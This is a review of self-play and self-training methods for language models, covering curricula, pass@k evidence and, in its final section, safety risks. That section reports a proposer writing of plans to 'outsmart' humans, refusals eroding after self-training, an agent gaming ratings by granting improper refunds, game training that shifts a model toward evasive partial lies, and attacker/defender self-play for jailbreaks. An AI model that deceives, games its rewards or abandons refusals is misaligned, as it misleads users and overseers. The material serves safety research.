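PopuLoRA trains four proposers and four solvers. They share one frozen 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and each has its own LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights. At every step, the system pairs each proposer with a solver, favouring evenly matched pairs. It computes the proposer's reward by applying Absolute Zero's formula to that solver's attempts.

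Every ten steps, PopuLoRA replaces the lowest-rated quarter of the proposers and of the solvers with altered copies of the best ones, or with combinations of two. Changing an adapter takes seconds, and the new one then trains as usual.

For comparison, Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a single adapter to play both roles. Its success rate on its own problems rose to almost 100% within 200 steps, while its programs became shorter and simpler. By step 100, it was writing programs that did little more than multiply a number by 3. In the population, success rates rose and fell repeatedly, and the programs became longer and more complex and kept covering new combinations of program features through step 200.

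The single model ended up writing very easy problems, which is a little strange because a problem that the solver always gets right earns the proposer nothing. The penalty of −1 for an invalid problem may partly explain this. Suppose complex programs fail to run a quarter of the time and otherwise earn 0.3. Their average reward is 0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 = −0.025, slightly worse than the 0 that a trivial program reliably earns. But the population had the same penalty, so separating the roles must also have made a difference.

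On held-out tests, the average member of the population did better than the single model. It scored 27.0 on LiveCodeBench, compared with the single model's 17.3, and averaged 38.2 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.1. It led by less than two points on each of two other coding tests.

The comparison gives each adapter the same amount of training, so the population received about eight times as much in total. Because the adapters share the frozen model, the full run took only 1.31 times as long as the single-model run. Still, some of the benefit could have come from the additional training.

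A population may not be necessary to avoid the drift towards easy problems. One proposer and one solver with separate adapters also avoided it, and the pair beat the single model on most benchmarks. These results fit those of R-Zero and Tool-R0, although SPADE improved over a longer run with shared weights.

### How long the remedies have lasted

The words "round" and "iteration" can make these experiments sound longer than they were. The table gives the number of training steps, although the amount of data per step varies between systems.

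| System | Main remedy | Length of the test |
|---|---|---|
| R-Diverse | Penalize repeated methods of solution, including old ones | 5 rounds: 25 proposer steps and 75 solver steps |
| Prism | Reward neglected topics | 4 rounds: 24 proposer steps and 80 solver steps |
| PopuLoRA | Train separate proposers and solvers | 200 steps, or 100 for the largest population |
| SPADE | Provide documents and a memory of useful games | 400 steps |

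R-Diverse outperformed R-Zero over five rounds, while R-Zero declined within that time. Tool-R0's smaller models also stopped improving within five rounds. R-Diverse's results don't show what would happen over hundreds of solver steps.

SPADE has the best evidence that outside documents help, because removing them reduced both variety and test scores over a fairly long run. Documents also helped in SPICE's experiments. SPADE and R-Diverse both make a strong case for memory, but they use it in opposite ways. R-Diverse penalizes questions that resemble old ones, while SPADE shows the proposer old games as starting points. SPADE's memory holds only 200 of the about 2,400 games produced in a full run.

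Some remedies have a limit that a longer run would reach. Prism's proposer had already covered 107 of its 128 clusters, and the reward can't detect topics outside them. SPADE's 2,400 games drew on a collection of 15,000 documents, so even the 400-step run didn't test what happens when the proposer has used most of them.

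## How much of the improvement still depends on human data?

People wrote the documents that SPADE's games are based on. They also chose the six skills the games train and the format the programs follow. Other self-play systems use no documents or skill lists, but each depends on something people prepared.

### What people supplied to five systems

| System | Starting model | Rules or environments | Prompts and skill lists | Source documents | Checking tools |
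|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL | Mainly base models | Three existing games | A prompt for each player | None | Game programs |
| PAPRIKA | Model with assistant training | Ten groups of tasks | Instructions for the simulated users and the judge | None | Programs and a GPT-4o-mini judge |
| Absolute Zero | Base models, some with extra training on code | Python and three kinds of problem | A prompt for each role and one starting program | None | Python interpreter |
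| SPICE | Base models | Two question formats | Instructions for writing questions | 20,000 texts | Software that compares answers |
| SPADE | Models with assistant training | A standard format for programs | Six skills and instructions for writing games | 15,000 mathematics and science texts | Programs that test the code |

The largest human contribution is the text used to pretrain the starting models. PAPRIKA's and SPADE's starting models had also been through assistant training, which usually relies on human demonstrations and preferences. PAPRIKA also uses human data indirectly through GPT-4o-mini, which runs four of its ten task groups.

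The table leaves out smaller decisions, such as adjusting SPADE's difficulty target by hand and choosing its best checkpoint by benchmark score.

### What "zero data" means

The titles of the Absolute Zero, R-Zero and Tool-R0 papers all include "zero data". The phrase applies only to the last stage of training, in which the researchers gave the model no existing set of problems or answers. It doesn't cover pretraining, and the new problems generated in the last stage may still depend on human writing.

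An experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests how much pretraining shapes the problems a model writes. When they asked several models to write requests without examples, the mix of topics differed markedly between models. Giving a model 175 existing instructions to work from moved its requests closer to those instructions.

### Counting one success in many attempts

If the starting model already knows so much, self-play might only make it use that knowledge more reliably. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem with success rate p, the chance of at least one success is

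pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has ten problems. Before training, the model solves each of eight problems in 10% of its attempts and never solves the other two. The table compares this model with three possible results of training.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8% | 46% | 80% |
| Solves the same eight problems 60% of the time | 48% | 80% | 80% |
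| Solves seven of them 80% of the time and never the eighth | 56% | 70% | 70% |
| Solves the same eight 60% of the time and a ninth 10% of the time | 49% | 86% | 90% |

A model that has only become more reliable scores much higher than the original with one attempt per problem (k = 1) and the same with 256 (k = 256). A model that has learned to solve a ninth problem scores almost the same as the more reliable model at k = 1, but ten points higher at k = 256. A model that can no longer solve one of the original's problems scores highest of all at k = 1 and lowest at k = 256.

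Real tests are less clear because failed attempts can't prove that a model will never solve a problem. A model with a true success rate of one in a thousand has only a 23% chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts. Lucky guesses can also make a model seem able to solve a problem when it can't. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would also include the right one about 23% of the time. This favours a model whose wrong answers are more varied, which is often the untrained one.

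### Do trained models solve new problems?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but on the mathematics benchmarks the original models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128.

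To check how often the models had guessed their correct answers, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems each model had solved. The original model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Guessing is even less of a concern in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests. They conclude that current training narrows the range of problems a model can solve, while imitating a stronger model can widen it.

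Their models trained on existing problems, so the result might not apply to self-play. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, repeated the test with Absolute Zero's versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 7B. On two programming benchmarks and AIME, self-play helped at small k, but the original models did better at large k, though not by a statistically significant margin.

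Chae and colleagues take this as a sign that self-play preserves more of the original model's range than ordinary reinforcement learning does. That may be true, but their pass@k curves compare the self-play models only with the originals. A direct comparison would also need a model trained on existing problems and tested in the same way.

They also argue that self-play can't produce solutions outside the original model's "support", meaning the solutions to which it gives some probability. Taken literally, this hardly limits self-play, since a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. In practice, training can only reward a solution that turns up in an attempt. Even this limit isn't absolute, because learning from one problem also changes the model's answers to others.

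Chae and colleagues also measured entropy, or how spread out the model's choices of the next token were. It fell during self-play, which fits the idea that the model was concentrating on fewer solutions. In the 3B model, entropy fell more slowly when only the solver was learning.

Easy practice problems don't fully explain the lack of new ability at large k. Chae and colleagues collected 800 output-prediction problems from different points in training and had the original and trained 7B models attempt each one eight times. The later problems were harder and led to longer answers. This conflicts with the PopuLoRA experiments, in which a single model trained with Absolute Zero's method soon wrote trivial programs. Both studies used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but PopuLoRA trained only a small adapter, so the method may be sensitive to such details. Aiming for problems that the solver gets right half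 the time lowered validation accuracy by 2% compared with Absolute Zero's usual reward.

For agents, the distinction between reliability and ability matters less than these tests suggest. If a task takes 20 actions and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete the task in only 1.2% of attempts. If training raises the success rate for each action to 98%, the agent will complete the task in 67% of attempts. By the pass@k standard, the original agent could already do the task, since it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, but it would be too unreliable to use for something like booking a flight.

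### Rewarding what the model already believes

The starting model matters even more when its own answers determine the reward, as they do for R-Zero's solver. He and colleagues worked out what happens when training rewards whichever answer wins a vote. If the odds of the winning answer are its probability divided by the probability of all other answers, then in one round

new odds ≤ old odds × e^(1/β)

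where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous round's model. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40%, right or wrong, could rise to 64%, 83% and 93% in three rounds.

Even when the model gives only that answer, it will reach it by the same solutions as before, in the same proportions relative to one another. Training will have removed the solutions that led to other answers without adding any new ones.

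He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confident answers. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer, whether or not it was right.

Training on a problem that the model kept getting wrong could still help it solve other problems. In six such runs, the model learned to solve two problems it hadn't trained on. But these were the same two problems that had changed from wrong to right in other runs, when the model trained on them directly. It was probably already solving them some of the time, so this is weak evidence that it learned something new.

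He et al. also used the time a model took to collapse to measure how well its initial confidence matched correctness. They trained seven models with majority-vote rewards and counted the steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards were accurate. Models that took longer to collapse also improved more under ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. So even reliable rewards seem to work best on a model that is already more confident when it is right.

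An outside checker removes one part of the problem, because a Python interpreter doesn't become less accurate as the model changes. But the checker can only reject wrong solutions, so the model still has to produce the right one. Absolute Zero used an interpreter and still showed no gain at large k.

A model can sometimes check its own answers if checking is much easier than solving. He et al. tested this with the number puzzle Countdown. The model judged whether its own expressions were correct, and its true success rate kept rising. A version of Qwen3-1.7B with assistant training improved from above 60% to over 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base model improved with only one of them. Assistant training therefore made the method more dependable, and that training is an indirect source of human data.

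### The best evidence for new ability

Some results are harder to explain by greater reliability alone. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without the answers, rewarding it for matching the majority answer among its own attempts. Before training, a majority vote over 1,024 attempts was right on 50.8% of the problems. After training, a single attempt was right 68.1% of the time. If training had only reinforced the original majority answers, accuracy couldn't have risen much above 50.8%, so some of the majority answers must have changed.

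He and colleagues conclude that the model can now solve a broader range of problems. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because the original model may have occasionally produced the right answers without those answers winning the vote. Pass@k would be a better comparison. The model also trained on the test questions, and it is the same model whose mathematics scores rose with random rewards.

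Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did measure pass@k. They had a model attempt each training problem up to 256 times, chose ten problems that it solved only after many attempts and ten that it failed to solve, and trained it to imitate a teacher's solutions to them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on a range of problems matched to its current level. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than before training, averaged over five models and three mathematics benchmarks, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point.

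About 60 worked solutions per model produced this large improvement. The result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' earlier finding that a stronger model can teach new reasoning. Cai and colleagues say that some outside guidance is needed when every attempt at a problem fails.

In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026), the guidance comes instead from another copy of the model, the proposer. The system, SOAR, rewards the proposer when its practice problems improve the solver's results on a set of hard problems. The starting model had failed all 128 attempts at each of these hard problems. Rewarding improvement is more direct than rewarding a target success rate, because the proposer gets nothing for practice that doesn't help with the hard problems.

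The strongest evidence from self-play is still the theorem-proving work of Bailey and colleagues. Over 200 rounds, their 7-billion-parameter model made 1,600 attempts at each of the original theorems and proved more of them than either ordinary reinforcement learning or repeated attempts without training. The comparison with repeated attempts serves the same purpose as a pass@k test, and Lean rules out lucky guesses. For the last 300 theorems the model proved, more of the practice theorems written for each target were at a suitable level as the model got closer to proving it. The practice theorems may have served as stepping stones, or the model may have just been getting better in general.

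But this success involved plenty of human input, including the target theorems and the guide's scoring rules. The starting model already had extensive training in Lean. GPT-5 mini removed theorems that had become impossible to prove when translated. The guide also needed 2,048 examples made with GPT-4.1 mini before it reliably gave its ratings in the right format. The result is good evidence that self-play can extend what a model can do, but it provides little evidence about whether self-play can do so without people.

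### Starting from random weights

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) removes human text from training altogether and starts both the proposer and the solver from random weights. The proposer writes short programs in a very simple language, and a computer runs them to produce sequences of bytes, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, 9. The solver learns to predict each byte from the ones before it. Any string of instructions in this language runs without an error, so even a random proposer can begin generating sequences.

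Rewarding the proposer for sequences that are hard to predict would lead it to produce random bytes. Cowsik and colleagues instead compare the change that learning from a new sequence would make to the solver's weights with the change that has built up since the halfway point of training so far. The reward is high when the two changes lie along the same line. A sequence that the solver has mastered earns little because it would hardly change the weights, and random bytes earn little because they would push the weights in unrelated directions.

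The proposer found programs for several well-known kinds of sequence. By round 512, it had produced one that followed the Fibonacci rule, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The researchers found no such program among 164 million random ones.

They then tested the solver on natural data, including web text, images, speech, music and computer code. The next table shows the average surprise, in bits per byte, for models with one million parameters. Lower is better, and a model that gave all 256 possible bytes equal probability would score 8.

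| Training | Web text | C code | Images | 8-bit audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 5.34 | 4.16 | 5.96 | 2.27 |
| Self-play with rewards shuffled between programs | 5.96 | 4.79 | 7.14 | 2.91 |
| Random programs | 7.75 | 7.92 | 7.83 | 3.93 |

Self-play improved the solver more than training on random programs did. On web text, about three-quarters of that extra improvement remained when the rewards were shuffled, so most of it didn't depend on rewarding the right programs. The reward mattered much more for images, where only 37% of the extra improvement remained.

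Predictions improved steadily with larger models and longer training. Cowsik and colleagues describe the trend with

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation and E is the loss that would remain however much they used. For web text, α was 0.123, so ten times as much computation would remove about 25% of the loss above E. Published values of α for ordinary training on text range from 0.048 to 0.099.

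Self-play still falls short of ordinary pretraining. The exponent describes how fast the loss approaches its limit, E, and that limit is higher for a model that has never seen natural data. At 5.34 bits per byte, a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely bytes, while large language models typically need about 1 bit or less. Even a simple artificial grammar designed by people prepared models better for text and code than self-play did, although self-play did better on images, music and audio.

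The models were also tiny. The largest had 24.4 million parameters, about a twentieth the size of Tool-R0's smallest model. Nobody yet knows whether the trend continues at a useful scale.

Human data had a small influence even here. The researchers chose the training settings by checking the solver's predictions on web text and DNA, though the models never trained on either. They also added ten shortcuts to the programming language, based on patterns common in human-written programs.

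Self-play of this kind may be more useful as preparation for ordinary training than as a replacement for it. When Cowsik and colleagues then trained the 24.4-million-parameter model on audio, its loss levelled off after 320 million tokens, compared with 496 million for a model starting from random weights. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. These counts exclude the self-play itself, and the difference in loss was much smaller by the end of training. Self-play also can't supply facts about the world. For example, the solver can't work out the capital of France from a program that generates the Fibonacci numbers.

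## What safety risks follow when the model chooses its own training tasks?

The less a system depends on human-written tasks, the less people know in advance about what the model will practise. Zhao and colleagues saw a possible warning sign when they trained Llama-3.1-8B with Absolute Zero, a method in which one model writes and solves problems about Python programs.

### A puzzle to outsmart humans

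At step 132, the Llama model, acting as the proposer, wrote reasoning in which it planned a "ludicrous and convoluted" function whose output would be extremely hard to predict. It then wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment".

The remark is less surprising in context. The researchers prompt the proposer to write a program that demands deep reasoning, as an I.Q. test for a "test subject". Its reward is also higher when the solver fails more often, as long as the solver sometimes succeeds. So trying to outsmart whoever attempts the puzzle is close to what the researchers asked for. The prompt doesn't mention less intelligent humans, but the model's pretraining text probably included many villains who talk that way.

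One such output shows that this training can produce alarming text. The reward didn't discourage it, because the proposer's score depended only on the format, the program and the solver's results. The output doesn't show that the model had a lasting aim or would act on one. To find out, researchers would need to count such remarks before and after training, try a more neutral prompt, and check whether the model's actions changed too. Zhao and colleagues mention several worrying outputs from the Llama model but give no count. They conclude that the method still needs oversight, which is sensible even if this remark was only role-play.

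### Refusals before and after self-training

Safety tests run before and after training give firmer evidence. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, sent harmful requests to the published Absolute Zero models based on Qwen2.5 and to the models they started from. Every self-trained model gave fewer safe responses than its starting model. The researchers also repeated the training of two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, tested them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually.

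These models started without assistant training, so they had little safety training to lose. A base model may also pass this kind of test by giving a muddled reply, in which case its score could fall just because its answers became more coherent.

The study's other two systems started from models that had already received further training, and they also became less safe. AgentGen trains a model on planning tasks in generated environments, and SEAgent is a computer-use agent that builds a curriculum from its own failures. After self-training, SEAgent carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites.

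In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) took three small models that already had assistant training and trained each for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and, separately, with EVOL-RL, another self-training method. The table shows how many of 520 harmful requests the models refused before and after EVOL-RL.

| Model | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.0% | 69.9% |
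| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.2% | 72.1% |

The number of requests the Qwen model failed to refuse rose from about 5 to about 157. Absolute Zero caused a similar drop in refusals. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps.

### Are self-written tasks to blame?

These tests don't show how much of the loss of safety came from letting the model choose its tasks. A better comparison would be to train the same model for just as long on human-written problems. That training might also make the model less safe, since *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that models can reason their way out of refusing after training on harmless reasoning problems.

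Shao and colleagues saw safety decline even when the data the model generated for itself contained nothing explicitly unsafe. A plausible explanation is that training only for correct answers gradually changes weights that refusals also depend on.

Refusals may need to be protected during training or restored afterwards. Shao and colleagues gave one Absolute Zero model brief safety training after self-play, but its share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, below its level before self-play. Adding safety examples during training worked better in *Self-Jailbreaking*, where as few as 50 examples made a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model much harder to misuse without weakening its reasoning. However, the model's written reasoning still contained arguments for complying with the harmful request in about 37% of its safe answers.

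To preserve refusals during self-training, Liu, Fu and Ho identified the internal features that contributed most to refusing, less than 2% of the total. Switching these off in the Llama model cut the refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing randomly chosen features had no consistent effect. When they penalized changes in the activity of the refusal features during self-training, the refusal rate stayed above 95%, and the models' reasoning improved about as much as without the penalty.

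A strong penalty also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. Liu, Fu and Ho kept the refusal rate for these requests below 18%, which is still high for an assistant. Their paper gives the penalty's weight in the main experiments as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. The higher value seems more likely, because a weight of 0.5 kept refusals of harmful requests at only about 90% in a separate test.

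An agent can also become less safe without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B save lessons from earlier tasks and consult them later. The rate at which it refused requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling it to treat the lessons only as references raised the rate to 66.9%. *SEABench* (2026) compared self-evolving agents with unchanged ones over 3,435 attempts each, and found 1,105 safety failures among the self-evolving agents and 833 among the unchanged ones. The benchmark rewrites its tasks to provoke failures, so these figures don't measure how often such agents fail in ordinary use.

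### Do games of deception make a model less honest?

Poker rewards bluffing, and a negotiator can gain by hiding what a good is worth. Hidden-role games reward deception even more directly, because some players can win only by concealing who they are. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training on such games affects a model's honesty elsewhere.

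The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three games. In Werewolves, for example, two hidden werewolves try to keep the villagers from voting them out. The model first learned to imitate stronger models' winning games, then trained with GRPO, using the game's result as the reward. Before and after each stage, the researchers tested the model on 290 simulated conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a known fault in a product. Another model, GPT-6-Luna, played the human and judged the answers.

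| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 steps | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Reinforcement learning on the games made partial lies, which include concealing the problem and answering evasively, much more common and outright falsehoods less common. The share of truthful answers didn't change significantly, so by this measure the games changed how the model deceived people more than how often. An evasive answer can be harder to catch than a false one, so this shift isn't entirely reassuring.

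The model's play changed in a similar way. As a hidden player, it accused players it knew to be innocent in 22% of its speeches after imitation and 40% after 240 steps. Statements it knew to be false fell from 13% to 7%. An accusation is safer for a liar because the other players often can't disprove it. Some of what the model learned was specific to its opponent. After 180 steps, its win rate as a hidden player had risen from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma-3-27B, its training opponent, but hadn't changed against an unfamiliar model.

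This directly tests deception outside the game, but it doesn't test self-play, because only one player in each game was learning. He and colleagues also tried letting a single model control both teams, but that run collapsed near step 90, and they don't report an honesty test for it. There seems to be no equivalent test for models trained on negotiation games like SPIRAL's.

*Four Bridges* (2026) measured deception by leading models in a specially designed game. The average rate was 73%, and individual models ranged from 6% to 100%. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage deception when deception is rewarded, and that models may also deceive in other settings with similar incentives. They present this as speculation because they didn't train models on the game and test them elsewhere. However, honesty training developed in other settings did reduce deception in the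 game.

### Inspecting tasks that keep changing

If all the tasks exist before training, people can read them before it starts. A proposer that learns during training keeps writing new tasks as the solver improves, so an early review may reveal little about what the model will practise later. There can also be too much to read. The games from SPADE's full run total roughly 770,000 lines of code, and Absolute Zero requests 192 new problems per step, or 38,400 over 200 steps.

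The experiments above don't test whether reviewing tasks makes training safer. Reviewing them probably wouldn't have prevented the decline in refusals, because the tasks looked harmless. But it could reveal other problems, such as environments that reward the wrong behaviour or a proposer that games its own reward.

People can still inspect a changing set of tasks if the system keeps good records. Zhao and colleagues stored Absolute Zero's valid problems, tracked how complex the programs were and how much they differed from earlier ones, and released the code, models and logs. This let Chae and colleagues rerun the training and study how the problems' difficulty changed. The record of the proposer's reasoning also matters, because the finished puzzle alone might not have revealed the plan to outsmart humans.

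Filters help less with this kind of oversight. Absolute Zero's ban on risky packages protects the computer that runs the programs, but its data filters don't assess what the model might learn from solving a problem.

A more complete record would link each task to the version of the model that wrote it, the examples or documents in its prompt, the gate's decision and the solver's results. It would also keep the rejected tasks, because a change in the proposer's behaviour might appear there first. People could then read a random sample from each stage of training. If 1% of tasks share a fault, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If only 0.1% do, the chance is 26%, so people would also need targeted searches to find rare faults.

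SPADE writes each set of games before training on it, which leaves a convenient point for a person or a separate model to check the set, although waiting for people would slow the run.

Shao and colleagues recommend permanent logs of every change an agent makes to itself, saved versions that developers can restore, and human approval for high-impact actions. Restoring an old version helps only if someone notices the problem, so developers also need to repeat the same safety tests throughout training. In one of the study's memory experiments, a simulated customer-service agent behaved stably at first but became much less safe by round 60. According to the logs, it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

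### Playing attacker and defender

Self-play can also train a model to be safer if the game rewards safety. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both an attacker and a defender. The attacker rewrites requests, trying to disguise harmful ones and make harmless ones look suspicious. The defender answers without seeing the attacker's reasoning.

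A separate judge model decides whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the defender refused. The defender earns a reward for avoiding harm and for refusing only when it should, and the attacker receives the opposite reward. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. The attacker also earns a reward for keeping the original request's intent, and both roles earn one for using the right format.

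The paper proves that if the game reaches an equilibrium, the defender will answer every request safely, according to the judge. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always scores zero. If some request led to a harmful answer with a negative score, the defender could do better by refusing it, so the game would not be at equilibrium. Training may never reach equilibrium in practice.

Liu and colleagues trained five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The first two columns cover disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that look suspicious, and the last shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers over GPT-4o's on ordinary instructions.

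| Training | Harmful answers | Help with harmless requests | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only, fixed attacks | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |
| Self-play without imitation | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |

In the middle two rows, the model was also trained to imitate its own earlier answers, to preserve its general usefulness. Self-play without this imitation training made the model safer still but much worse at following ordinary instructions. The trade-off was less favourable for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Even with imitation training, its preference score fell from 24.7% to 21.4%, and the rate at which it helped with harmless requests that look suspicious fell from 98.4% to 93.6%.

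Training both the attacker and the defender also kept the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic made up more than 30%. This fits the finding that self-play trained a better defender than fixed attacks did.

The method still relies on people for 26,000 starting requests and, indirectly, for the judge. A model could learn to satisfy the judge without becoming safer, but Liu and colleagues found improvements with other judges too. The trained models remained vulnerable to attackers that adapt over several turns. The strongest such attack succeeded 66% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter model, down from 76% before training.
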